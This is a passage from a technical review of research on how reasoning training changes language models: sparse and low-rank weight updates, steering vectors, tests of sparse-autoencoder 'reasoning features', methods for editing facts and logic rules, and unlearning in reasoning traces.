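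Rounding does not explain everything, because the visible changes are not scattered at random. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, with different data and RL algorithms. In one middle layer, about 58% of the positions that changed in either of two runs changed in both, moderately more than the roughly 43% expected by chance. RL also tended not to change the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, while SFT tended to change them. RL performed worst when the researchers restricted it to those weights, and closely followed ordinary training when they restricted it to small weights outside that group.

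They also rewrote parts of the model in rotated coordinates, which changes the individual weights but not the function the model computes. The overlap in changed positions between runs then disappeared. The pattern of changed positions therefore depends on the coordinates used for the pretrained model's weights, and it doesn't show where the reasoning knowledge is stored.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, set a higher bar. He counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. In a 14-billion-weight model after 200 steps of RL, and in a 32-billion-weight model after 100 steps of RL with a LoRA, no weight met this standard. The change in the 14-billion-weight model was about 0.1% of the overall size of its weights. (Verma's table has 0.001%, but his figures for the separate components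 fit only if that number is a fraction and the percent sign is a slip.)

Short training may account for much of this result. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 200 steps in the same direction add up to 0.0002, which is 1% of a standard deviation of 0.02. Longer runs could move weights past that 1% threshold.

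The three standards give different but compatible counts of the weights that changed after RL. Most changed at 32-bit precision, about a third changed in bfloat16 (for the 14-billion-weight model of Zhu and colleagues), and none changed when the threshold was 1% of a standard deviation. The update looks like tiny shifts across many weights, with no clear boundary around a subnetwork. Finding reasoning knowledge by listing the changed weights therefore requires choosing a threshold first. Tiny shifts can still matter, as the 14-billion-weight model's AIME score in thinking mode roughly halved after RL.

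### One direction per matrix

Tiny shifts can add up if they line up. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested for this with singular value decomposition, which writes any update as a sum of rank-1 pieces from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here σ₁ is the size of the first piece, and u₁ and v₁ are its column and row. Cai and colleagues kept only the first piece of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting models scored about 99% as high as the fully trained ones.

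They describe this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but their measure is the rank-1 version's accuracy divided by the trained model's accuracy. Suppose training raises a model from 60% to 80%, and the rank-1 version scores 79.2%. The rank-1 version then has 99% of the trained model's accuracy but 96% of the gain. If the model had started at 75%, the same 79.2% would be only 84% of the gain. The finding is still striking, because one component out of thousands accounts for most of the gain.

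This result does not show that reasoning knowledge is located in the first piece. Other large pieces also improved reasoning considerably when Cai and colleagues added them alone, although less than the first. The scaling also matters, because if the first piece were a tenth of the update's size, it would be added to the model at ten times its original strength. "Rank 1" here means one direction in each of several hundred matrices, so the whole model still changes in hundreds of ways.

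The updates from SFT and distillation were one to two orders of magnitude larger than those from RL, and many more pieces of them were needed before performance improved. They also changed the model's input token embeddings, which RL left almost unchanged. This fits the training objectives, since only SFT can require a model to imitate text it would rarely have written itself.

Cai and colleagues also found that the first piece moves along a nearly straight path during RL. By extrapolating from an early part of a run, they reached more than 96% of the final performance up to 2.5 times faster. Extrapolating from the weights is useful for predicting where training is heading, but it doesn't predict what the model will do with a particular problem.

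A small study of chess found similar concentration. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) used a LoRA of rank 32 to train a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words. On average, the change from RL used the equivalent of only 2.5 of the 32 available directions. This change had little in common with the change from a separate RL run in which the model wrote out its reasoning. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.034, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

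Balashov's near-full-rank result and Cai and colleagues' rank-1 result can both be correct. Rank counts every independent direction, however weak, which is why update B has rank 4 although 97% of it lies in one direction. Rounding also adds weak directions. If training produced an exact rank-1 update, storing the weights in bfloat16 would delete the smallest changes at irregular positions, leaving a sparser update of much higher rank.

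### A rank-1 adapter trained from the start

A low-rank change can suffice even if ordinary training doesn't produce one. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, showed that a low-rank change suffices for SFT by restricting the change in advance. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of R1's traces in two ways, once by changing all its weights and once through a rank-1 LoRA on seven matrices in every layer. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights.

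| Test | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has 30 problems, so the 73% corresponds to 8 extra correct answers out of a possible 11. The LoRA result is compatible with the finding that SFT updates need many rank-1 pieces. Cutting an update down after training discards whatever training had spread over the other directions, whereas a LoRA with one direction per matrix is trained under that limit from the start. The two methods may produce quite different weight changes with similar scores.

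People can inspect an adapter this small. At each token, each rank-1 component produces one number, which measures how far its input points in one direction. The whole adapter produces 448 of these numbers per token. Ward and colleagues collected the passages that made each number largest and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. One component responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. The language model classified about 22% of the components as having a single clear meaning, roughly the same share as for ordinary units in the network. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers raised the share to 62%.

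These descriptions have little causal support so far. Ward and colleagues got inconclusive results when they used the directions for steering. They saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to backtrack repeatedly. They learned more by switching off groups of components. Without the attention components, which move information between tokens, the model still beat the version without chain-of-thought training. Without the other components, which process each token separately, it did poorly on all three tests and fell below that version on one. This shows broadly where the change is, but not what the components compute.

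### Steering the base model with a few vectors

Researchers can also compare activations instead of weights. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) used a language model to label the sentences in traces by function, such as deducing, backtracking or expressing uncertainty. Models distilled from R1 wrote about twice as many sentences as comparable models without that training (27.6 against 14.4) and used a larger share of them to backtrack or express uncertainty.

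The steering vector for backtracking was the average activation at passages where a distilled model backtracked, minus the average over the whole dataset. On 50 new tasks, adding this vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples had similar effects on those behaviours. The experiment measured only how much of each behaviour appeared in the trace, so it doesn't show whether the models backtracked at the right moments.

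The hybrid model in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* addresses the choice of moment. Venhoff and colleagues built it from a base model and a version of the same model after chain-of-thought training, as follows:

1. They train a small sparse autoencoder on the trained model's activations, averaged over each sentence. This sorts its reasoning sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as verifying a result.
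2. They run both models on traces that the trained model wrote, and note every token at which the two would continue differently. The category most active in the trained model at that token becomes the token's label.
3. For each category, they train one vector to push the base model towards the trained model's choice at those tokens. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply it.
4. On a new problem, both models read the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the trained model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

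The result is the share of the gap between the two models' scores that the hybrid closes. On MATH500, for example, a base model with 32 billion weights scored 61.1%, its RL-trained version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%. The hybrid closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or about 60%.

| Base model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap recovered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
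| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on R1's traces | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for SFT models, but that figure matches their results only if it includes the model trained with both SFT and RL. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The comparison at 32 billion weights is the most convincing because all three models were trained from the same base model.

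The vectors were active on only 5–12% of tokens for the RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues also tested each component separately on two of these models. Choosing the category at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions removed the whole gain for the smaller model but left 28% for the larger.

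Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while SFT on another model's traces installs new ones. The evidence for the claim about RL is good but incomplete. On the two harder tests, the hybrids for the 7- and 32-billion-weight models recovered only 49 to 60% of the gap, leaving up to about half of the improvement unexplained. The evidence for the claim about SFT is weaker because it rests on the vectors' failure to reproduce what SFT taught. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may simply have been a poor tool for this.

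Deciding when to use each kind of step can also require substantial reasoning. With 15 categories, each choice carries at most about 4 bits of information, which is far too little to spell out an answer but may be enough to guide the model to one. Where the base model is about equally likely to take a sound step or make a mistake, a single bit can determine whether it solves the problem. To know when to backtrack, the trained model may have to notice the error, and noticing errors is a large part of reasoning. The experiment suggests that the base model can carry out the steps, but it doesn't show that choosing them is easier.

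### Small changes at uncertain tokens

Verma found a similar concentration in a model's outputs. He measured how much RL changed the log-probability of each of 2,048 tokens of mathematics that a base model had written. The 5% of tokens that changed most accounted for half of the total change, and the changes were largest where the base model's predictions were least certain.

Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose a small update adds 0.1 to the score that the model converts into a token's probability. The token's log-probability rises by about 0.049 if its probability was 50%, but by only about 0.001 if it was 99%, because the probability was already close to its maximum. Almost any small update would therefore seem to concentrate on uncertain tokens, so a random update of the same size would be a useful control.

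Verma also compared the two models over repeated attempts at 30 problems. RL raised the success rate of single attempts by 2.1 percentage points. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 problems at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19. This agrees with the view that RL makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. But a difference of one problem is no evidence of a loss, and 30 problems are too few to rule out a modest gain. Verma limits the conclusion to his own training recipe.

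### A backtracking signal in the base model

The hybrid recovered almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and an experiment on the same two models suggests why. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran both models on traces generated by the distilled model. They computed a steering vector from each model's activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the distilled model started to backtrack, which is usually where the previous sentence begins.

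The vectors from the base model and the distilled model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas random directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to 0. The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something that precedes backtracking, and the training taught the model to backtrack in response to it.

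This helps reconcile the view that SFT reuses what is already in the model with the view that it adds something new. The signal was present before training, but the response to it was new, which is why steering the base model could not reproduce that response. A developer who wanted to stop the backtracking could therefore leave the signal alone and look for the part of the model that responds to it, which Ward and colleagues did not identify.

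Ward and colleagues could not say what the signal means either. The vector did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait" or "but", so it represents more than those words, perhaps doubt or the end of a line of argument. It was also present throughout the text, including many places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They suspect that it is one of several triggers. They measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", and adding random noise to the activations also raised the frequency of "Wait", although less than the vector did. They studied only one pair of models and present the result as an existence proof.

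### Testing supposed reasoning features

Researchers often look for reasoning inside a model by running a sparse autoencoder on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, then picking the features that are more active on the traces. But traces also differ from ordinary text in their wording, so this method would also pick a feature that only detects the word "wait".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason to expect such features. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for every feature it uses, which makes it more likely to capture a signal that is strong in one direction than one spread across many. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the trace of a stock phrase, and a second part that varies with the content of the reasoning. The second part also has a total strength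 of 1, but is spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every reading and sets anything below zero to zero, the cue is reduced to 0.8 and nearly all of the second part is removed. The real training process is more complicated, and Ma and colleagues present the calculation as motivation rather than proof.

Ma and colleagues then tried to falsify the claim that these features capture reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the features became significantly more active. This range includes weak responses, and they graded each feature by its strongest response across several ways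 of inserting the words. For the three models in their main results, 23 to 66% of the features had a large response.

The remaining features depended on more than a few words, so Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 from each combination to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects and two kinds of counterexample. These were non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning meant not to activate it. Non-reasoning text counted if it reached at least half the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three valid counterexamples of each kind.

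None of the 248 features examined this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the test classed 236 of them with high confidence as false leads. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

Under the study's strict standard, a genuine feature had to respond to reasoning in any wording but not to text that merely resembled reasoning. No agreed example of such a feature exists, so it is hard to know whether one would have passed ten rounds of adversarial testing. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. Reasoning could be spread over many features, each of which looks like a phrase detector when examined alone.

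The result does not directly refute the hybrid model, because Venhoff and colleagues used 5 to 15 broad categories of sentences, while Ma and colleagues tested autoencoders with 16,384 features or more. The small autoencoders were also more stable. In one model, an average of 93% of the features reappeared when Venhoff and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from a different random seed, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. But stable features can still be detecting stock phrases, which are stable too. The hybrid's score shows that the categories were useful for steering, but a category labelled "verification" may still respond to the usual wording of verification.

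### Control without understanding

So far, being able to change a behaviour has not guaranteed being able to explain it, or vice versa. Adding the backtracking vector makes the distilled model backtrack, but researchers do not know what the vector represents, and measuring it in the activations does not reliably predict when the model will backtrack on its own. Many components of the rank-1 adapter have a plausible description, but steering with them gave no clear result.

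Steering a feature can also change a model's score simply by disrupting its output. Ma and colleagues steered one model with each of its three top-ranked features, and its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The lowest score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering probably disrupted the model's ability to give a proper answer at all, so the drop is weak evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

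A vector that seems to make a model check its work after writing that 7 × 26 is 182 might make it redo the multiplication, or might only make it write "let me check" and repeat the number. To tell which, a researcher would need to predict which wrong products the model will catch and then confirm the predictions on new problems. The hybrid comes closest to this kind of test, because its builders specified which vectors the base model needed and measured whether they worked. But it has to run the trained model alongside the base model to determine when to use each vector, so the knowledge of when to use each kind of reasoning is still inside the trained model, which the builders set out to explain.

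## Attempts to edit or erase reasoning knowledge

Steering is temporary, so a lasting change has to be made in the weights. Researchers worked out how to edit single facts this way before they tried to edit reasoning.

### How to edit a fact

In this research, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Marie Curie discovered radium". ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the object with another, such as krypton. This locate-and-edit method finds where the network seems to retrieve the fact and calculates a change to the weights there.

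ROME treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. The activations at "Marie Curie" serve as a key k, and W turns this key into a value Wk that leads later layers to "radium". The editor searches for a value v* that leads to "krypton" instead, then changes W so that the same key produces v*. The simplest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

This is a rank-1 update, and it shifts the output for any other key k′ by (v* − Wk)(k · k′)/(k · k). The output doesn't change for a key perpendicular to k, and it changes a tenth as much for a key of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to k. ROME's full formula also uses statistics about the keys in ordinary text to reduce this side effect.

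MEMIT, a later method from the same research group, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. AlphaEdit (2024) removes the part of the update that would change the model's output on knowledge the editor wants to keep.

Even a fact is less self-contained than an entry in a lookup table. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied questions that chain facts together, such as which country Mark Trumbo's sport comes from. If an edit changes his sport from basketball to football, the answer should change from the USA to Italy. Existing methods often fail to produce the new answer when the edited fact is an intermediate step. Yang and colleagues found that neurons representing the intermediate entity activate neurons in other layers, which contribute the next fact. They edited both groups and reported multi-hop accuracy 9.4% above the best earlier method on GPT-J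 and 37.5% above it on Qwen3-8B. Leaving out either group lowered accuracy considerably.

### Why a procedure is harder to edit

A locate-and-edit method needs a key, a recognisable pattern in the input to which the edit can be tied. If a fact concerns only Marie Curie, her name can serve as the key. The rule for splitting a multiplication into parts has no such name, and the prompts that require it may share almost no words. Editing the weights for one of those prompts may therefore teach the model only a new answer to that problem.

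A procedure also shares parts, such as addition, with other procedures, and an edit to it is harder to check. A tester can see at once whether the model writes "krypton", but needs many problems to find out whether the model has adopted a rule, and many more to find out what else has changed.

### Editing a rule of logic

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, made the problem manageable by choosing propositional logic, where a reasoning pattern is an exact template. For example, if A or B implies C, and C is false, then B is false. Two problems can share this pattern but almost no vocabulary. One fills the template with meaningless strings of letters. In the other, uplift or erosion produces steep mountains, an area has none, and the question is whether erosion shaped it.

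Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion weights. They prompted it to answer only "True", "False" or "N/A", so it wrote no reasoning trace. The experiment therefore concerns reasoning within the network's layers and doesn't show how to edit the reasoning a model writes out.

To make an edit, Lei and colleagues trained the model on a single problem with its correct answer. Generality was the accuracy on other problems with the same template. Locality was meant to measure how many correct answers to other templates survived. (Their printed formula uses plain accuracy on those templates, but an unedited model that is right 60.7% of the time could hardly score above 90% on that measure. The reported figures presumably cover only problems it had already answered correctly.)

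With ordinary fine-tuning, a higher learning rate improved generality but reduced locality, so the edit affected more of the intended problems, but also more unintended ones.

### Circuit overlap and interference

Lei and colleagues suspected that edits spread between patterns that share a circuit. To find each pattern's circuit, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the answer. They ran the model on an original prompt and on an altered one, which had the same premises but asked only about the first variable in them. For a connection e, the estimated effect of swapping in the altered activation is

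EAP(e) = ∇ₑs · (vₑ(altered) − vₑ(original)),

where s is the log-probability of the correct answer, vₑ is the activation passing along the connection, and ∇ₑs is the rate at which s changes with it. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the activation changes by (−0.3, 0.2), the estimate is −0.8. The swap would make the correct answer much less likely, so the connection matters. This method gives estimates for all connections together, whereas swapping them one at a time would take a separate run for each. The price is that it assumes the effect is linear.

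They averaged the estimates over ten problems per pattern and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They then measured the distance between two circuits in three ways. One was the weighted Jaccard distance,

d = 1 − Σ min(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σ max(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where wᵢ and wⱼ are a connection's importance in the two circuits. Suppose three connections have importances of 3, 1 and 0 in one circuit and 2, 0 and 2 in the other. The minimums add up to 2 and the maximums to 6, so the distance is about 0.67. Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits with no common connections have a distance of 1.

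Finally, Lei and colleagues edited one pattern at a time and measured how much accuracy changed on each of the others. Accuracy tended to change more on patterns whose circuits were closer to that of the edited pattern. The correlation had the same sign for all three distances and held across random seeds, subsets of the data and amounts of editing. They call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as proportional to circuit overlap.

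"Law" is a strong word for a correlation found on one small model and simple logic problems, and a negative slope does not establish proportionality. The three distances also give less independent support than they seem to, because two of them are the same quantity as printed. The second, called edit distance, divides Σ|wᵢ − wⱼ| by Σ max(wᵢ, wⱼ), and |wᵢ − wⱼ| always equals max(wᵢ, wⱼ) − min(wᵢ, wⱼ).

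Lei and colleagues measured interference as the absolute change in accuracy, so it includes improvements as well as losses. Overlap may therefore predict that an edit will affect another pattern, but not whether it will help or harm. This would fit the gradient calculation for two tasks, where the dot product can be positive or negative.

The overlap and the interference might also have a common cause. Two patterns with similar premises could have similar circuits and respond to the same edit simply because the problems are alike. A better test would change the overlap and see whether the interference changes too.

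### Reshaping the circuits before the edit

The proposed method, REdit, comes close to such a test. Before making any edit, it trains the model to use similar circuits for problems with the same pattern and different circuits for different patterns. The training loss for one group of problems is

−log [ exp(w · w⁺) / (exp(w · w⁺) + Σⱼ exp(w · wⱼ)) ],

where w is the group's list of connection importances, scaled to length 1, w⁺ is the list for another group with the same pattern, and each wⱼ comes from a different pattern. If w · w⁺ is 0.9 and there is one other pattern with a similarity of 0.5, the loss is 0.51. Reducing that similarity to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.37.

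REdit has two safeguards against damage during this training. A KL penalty holds the model's output distribution steady on problems it already solves, and a projection halves the part of each training step that would change the loss on the problems in use. REdit also averages the results of short training runs on different patterns so that the reshaping carries over to patterns outside the training set. After 200 steps of reshaping, Lei and colleagues made the edit itself with an ordinary LoRA.

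The table gives generality / locality for the easiest and hardest problems. BIMT is an older method that encourages a network to form separate modules. Lei and colleagues adapted it and then applied the same LoRA edit.

| Method | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit (accuracy) | 60.7 | 45.1 |
| LoRA | 63.8 / 84.9 | 50.1 / 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 / 89.8 | 51.5 / 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 / 87.0 | 54.2 / 92.2 |
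| BIMT, then LoRA | 72.2 / 61.5 | 52.6 / 52.3 |
| REdit | 74.1 / 94.3 | 55.0 / 94.4 |

At Level 1, REdit did best on both measures. Its generality was 13.4 points above the unedited accuracy, while LoRA alone gained 3.1 points. But the edited model got about a quarter of the problems with the target pattern wrong, and lost about 6% of its correct answers on other problems. At Level 3, generality reached only 55.0%, on problems where guessing among three equally common answers would score 33%. REdit led AlphaEdit by 0.8 points, which is too small to mean much given the reported spread of 1.6 in REdit's own score.

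ROME was also notably worse than the other methods at correcting the problem each edit targeted. Lei and colleagues think this is because ROME edits only middle layers, while a reasoning pattern depends on components throughout the network.

The comparison somewhat favors REdit, because reshaping gives the model extra training on the benchmark. This training uses the correct answers, because it measures a connection's importance by its effect on the correct answer's probability. Reshaping alone raised accuracy modestly, most of all at Level 1, so some of the 13.4 points probably came from reshaping rather than the edits. But Lei and colleagues also found that reshaping the model on 20 to 80% of the patterns improved edits to the others, so the benefit was not limited to the patterns used in reshaping.

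After reshaping, the circuits of different patterns were further apart and edits interfered less. This is better evidence for the supposed law than the original correlation, although the safeguards could also have reduced the interference. At Level 1, leaving out either safeguard lowered locality by 4 to 5 points and generality by less than a point.

REdit also raised Level 1 generality on the smaller Gemma-3-1B, from 47.1% before editing to 70.8%, but locality was only 80.6%. On questions about dates, it raised Qwen's generality from 41.5% to 57.6%, with a locality of 90.7%. All the methods did worse on school mathematics than on logic, though REdit still came first. In every case the model gave a short answer without a reasoning trace.

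### Changing a fact in a model that reasons first

A model that writes a trace can depart from an edit at many points before it answers. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six editing methods on Vision-R1, a model that examines an image and writes a trace before answering. In one example, the image shows the Central Library of Mexico's national university, and the edit is meant to make the model identify it as Brasenose College, Oxford.

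Researchers usually test such edits by teacher forcing. They feed the model the desired answer one token at a time and check whether it predicts each next token. Nearly all the edits passed this test, but the model never writes a trace during it, so the test cannot detect problems in the trace.

Huang and colleagues then let the model write freely and had another language model read the results. They counted an edit as a "grounded success" only if the answer matched the edit and was explicitly based on it in the trace. This score was 5.5 to 99 percentage points below the teacher-forcing score. For LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't reason before answering, the gap was always under 23 points. They also recorded whether the output kept its normal layout, whether an irrelevant edit affected other questions, and whether the model used the new fact as an intermediate step in a longer chain.

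Some edits failed because they broke the output format. After editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, no outputs had a properly marked trace and answer. With GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook and leaves the original weights unchanged, 0.5% did. With IKE, which only puts the new fact in the prompt, 85.5% did.

A model may still be able to reason even when its output lacks the layout. Only 27.5% of the fine-tuned model's outputs were repetitive or garbled, compared with 68% for WISE. Many of the fine-tuned model's other outputs may have been direct answers. Training on a bare answer could easily teach a model to skip the trace, and skipping it would count against grounded success even if the answer were right.

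In other cases the model still produced a reasoning trace, but the trace led to an answer that contradicted the edit. The trace described the image and included its conflict with the new fact, and the answer followed the image. When Huang and colleagues kept the question but used a different image of the same subject, IKE's grounded success was 57.2% if the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8% if it was not. This is a failure for a developer who wants to insert a fact, but it is the right answer for a user who shows the model a photograph of a Mexican library. Since these edits were deliberately false, a low score partly reflects good use of evidence.

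Some edits also applied too narrowly. A model edited with GRACE could give the new answer for the original photograph but gave the old one for a different photograph of the same building.

Huang and colleagues' own system keeps new facts outside the weights and retrieves them when needed. It is trained once in how to use them. It achieved 96.9% grounded success when the image and the edit conflicted. But on unrelated questions about images, the edit left both the trace and the answer unaffected only 68.1% of the time.

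An edit can also disturb the plan a model follows in its reasoning trace. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking what the spouse of the author of *Three Sisters* does for a living. The model should look up the author, then the spouse, then the occupation. If an edit names a different author, the people change but the order of the lookups should stay the same.

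They took 300 such questions and applied MEMIT and three methods that supply new facts in the prompt. They then compared the lookups in Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning before and after the edits, with a score of 1 meaning identical plans. No method scored above 0.65, and MEMIT scored lowest. The reasoning traces sometimes broke off or turned to resolving the contradiction between the old fact and the new one.

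The score may exaggerate the disruption, because it compares the lookups position by position, and one extra step at the start would misalign every later step. Differences in wording would also lower the score, so even two unedited traces might not score 1. The low scores for the three prompt-based methods still show that a conflicting fact can disrupt a trace when the model's ability to plan is intact, since those methods don't change the weights. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model write the plan first, with blanks for the names, and fill in the blanks afterwards.

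### Original facts that survive an edit

The contradiction may persist because the edit leaves the old fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) examined ROME and MEMIT edits in three models that do not reason before answering. Right after the edits, the models almost always preferred the new fact. The researchers then looked for a small set of weight positions that all the edits depended on, and set the weights there to zero.

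The same set of weight positions reversed many different edits. Setting 4.5 to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer to zero made the models prefer the original fact again for 68 to 82% of edits not used to choose the positions. In 60 to 78% of cases, the model's top prediction returned to what it had been before the edit.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers concentrates on it. The original GPT-2 XL, for example, gave the true object an average probability of 4.5%, while the version edited with ROME gave the false object 87%. When the researchers blocked the shared positions before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

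The recovery is less surprising given that ROME makes only a rank-1 change to one matrix and leaves all other layers untouched, so much of the original information should survive. The test facts involved the same ten relations as the facts used to find the positions, so the result may not extend to every kind of edit.

These studies did not test whether suppressed facts return in the traces of a reasoning model. It seems plausible that they would, since a long trace approaches the same subject in several ways and an edit aimed at one phrasing may not cover them all. The edited facts that failed to carry over into chains of facts also suggest this.

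### Unlearning the answer but not the trace

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Researchers also use it to test faithfulness, by removing the content of a written step and seeing whether the answer changes. In the studies below, researchers try to remove information about a topic or a person, not a method of reasoning. The results show how hard it is to remove information from a trace without harming the model's ability to reason.

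Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, started from a standard method called RMU. For text on the topic to be forgotten, RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards a random vector. For other text, it keeps them close to their original values. The loss is

E‖M(x) − c·u‖² + γE‖M(x′) − M₀(x′)‖²,

where M(x) is the activation for a text x to be forgotten, u is the random vector, c sets its size, M₀(x′) is the original activation for a text x′ to be kept, and γ balances the two aims.

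They applied RMU to two models distilled from R1 and tested them on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They also used a language model to check the traces for leaks. A trace counted as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one. "Reasoning" in the table is the average score on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

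| Model and method | Correct answers on forgotten topic | Traces that leak | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, original | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R²MU | 30.7% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

RMU lowered answer accuracy to about 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But 19.7% of the smaller model's traces and 31.2% of the larger one's still leaked. The definition of a leak is broad, so these figures could include traces that ruled out a wrong option by luck. RMU still removed most of the original leakage. Making the model start with an empty trace, or penalising words such as "wait" during unlearning, helped only slightly.

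Wang and colleagues propose a repair, R²MU, that also pushes the activations of traces about the forgotten topic towards the random vector. To protect reasoning, it keeps the activations on a set of mathematical traces close to their original values. Without this protection, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. Erasing traces about one topic had destroyed its ability to solve mathematics problems, and this kind of interference makes locality difficult.

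With the protection, reasoning scores nearly returned to their original level. The MMLU score stayed 5 to 7 points below the original, about the same loss as with RMU. Two of the three reasoning tests are in mathematics, which the protection covers, so these scores are weaker evidence about other kinds of reasoning.

### Repairs and their costs

A model can stop leaking information because its output has become incoherent. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on R-TOFU, a benchmark in which a reasoning model learns about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. On 95 to 100% of questions about the forgotten authors, the output collapsed into repeated or incoherent tokens. The earlier evaluation would not have detected this collapse because it counted irrelevant content in a trace as successful forgetting.

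The collapse may be partly due to tuning, since Maccoby and Wang used the settings that had worked best for R²MU on a different benchmark. The authors to be forgotten also closely resemble the ones to be kept, which makes them harder to separate cleanly. A combined score for questions about other authors and general knowledge also fell, from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585.

Four more general unlearning methods had the opposite problem. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, 77 to 90% of the models' answers still contained facts they were supposed to forget. Three of these methods trained only on the trace tokens, so they were not guaranteed to remove the facts from the answers.

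How well a method seems to work also depends on the scoring. R-TOFU's original score for traces rewards text that differs from the trace the model learned, so a stream of full stops scores higher than a sensible trace that restates the question and then declines to answer. Maccoby and Wang therefore used only the part of the score based on a language model's reading of the trace.

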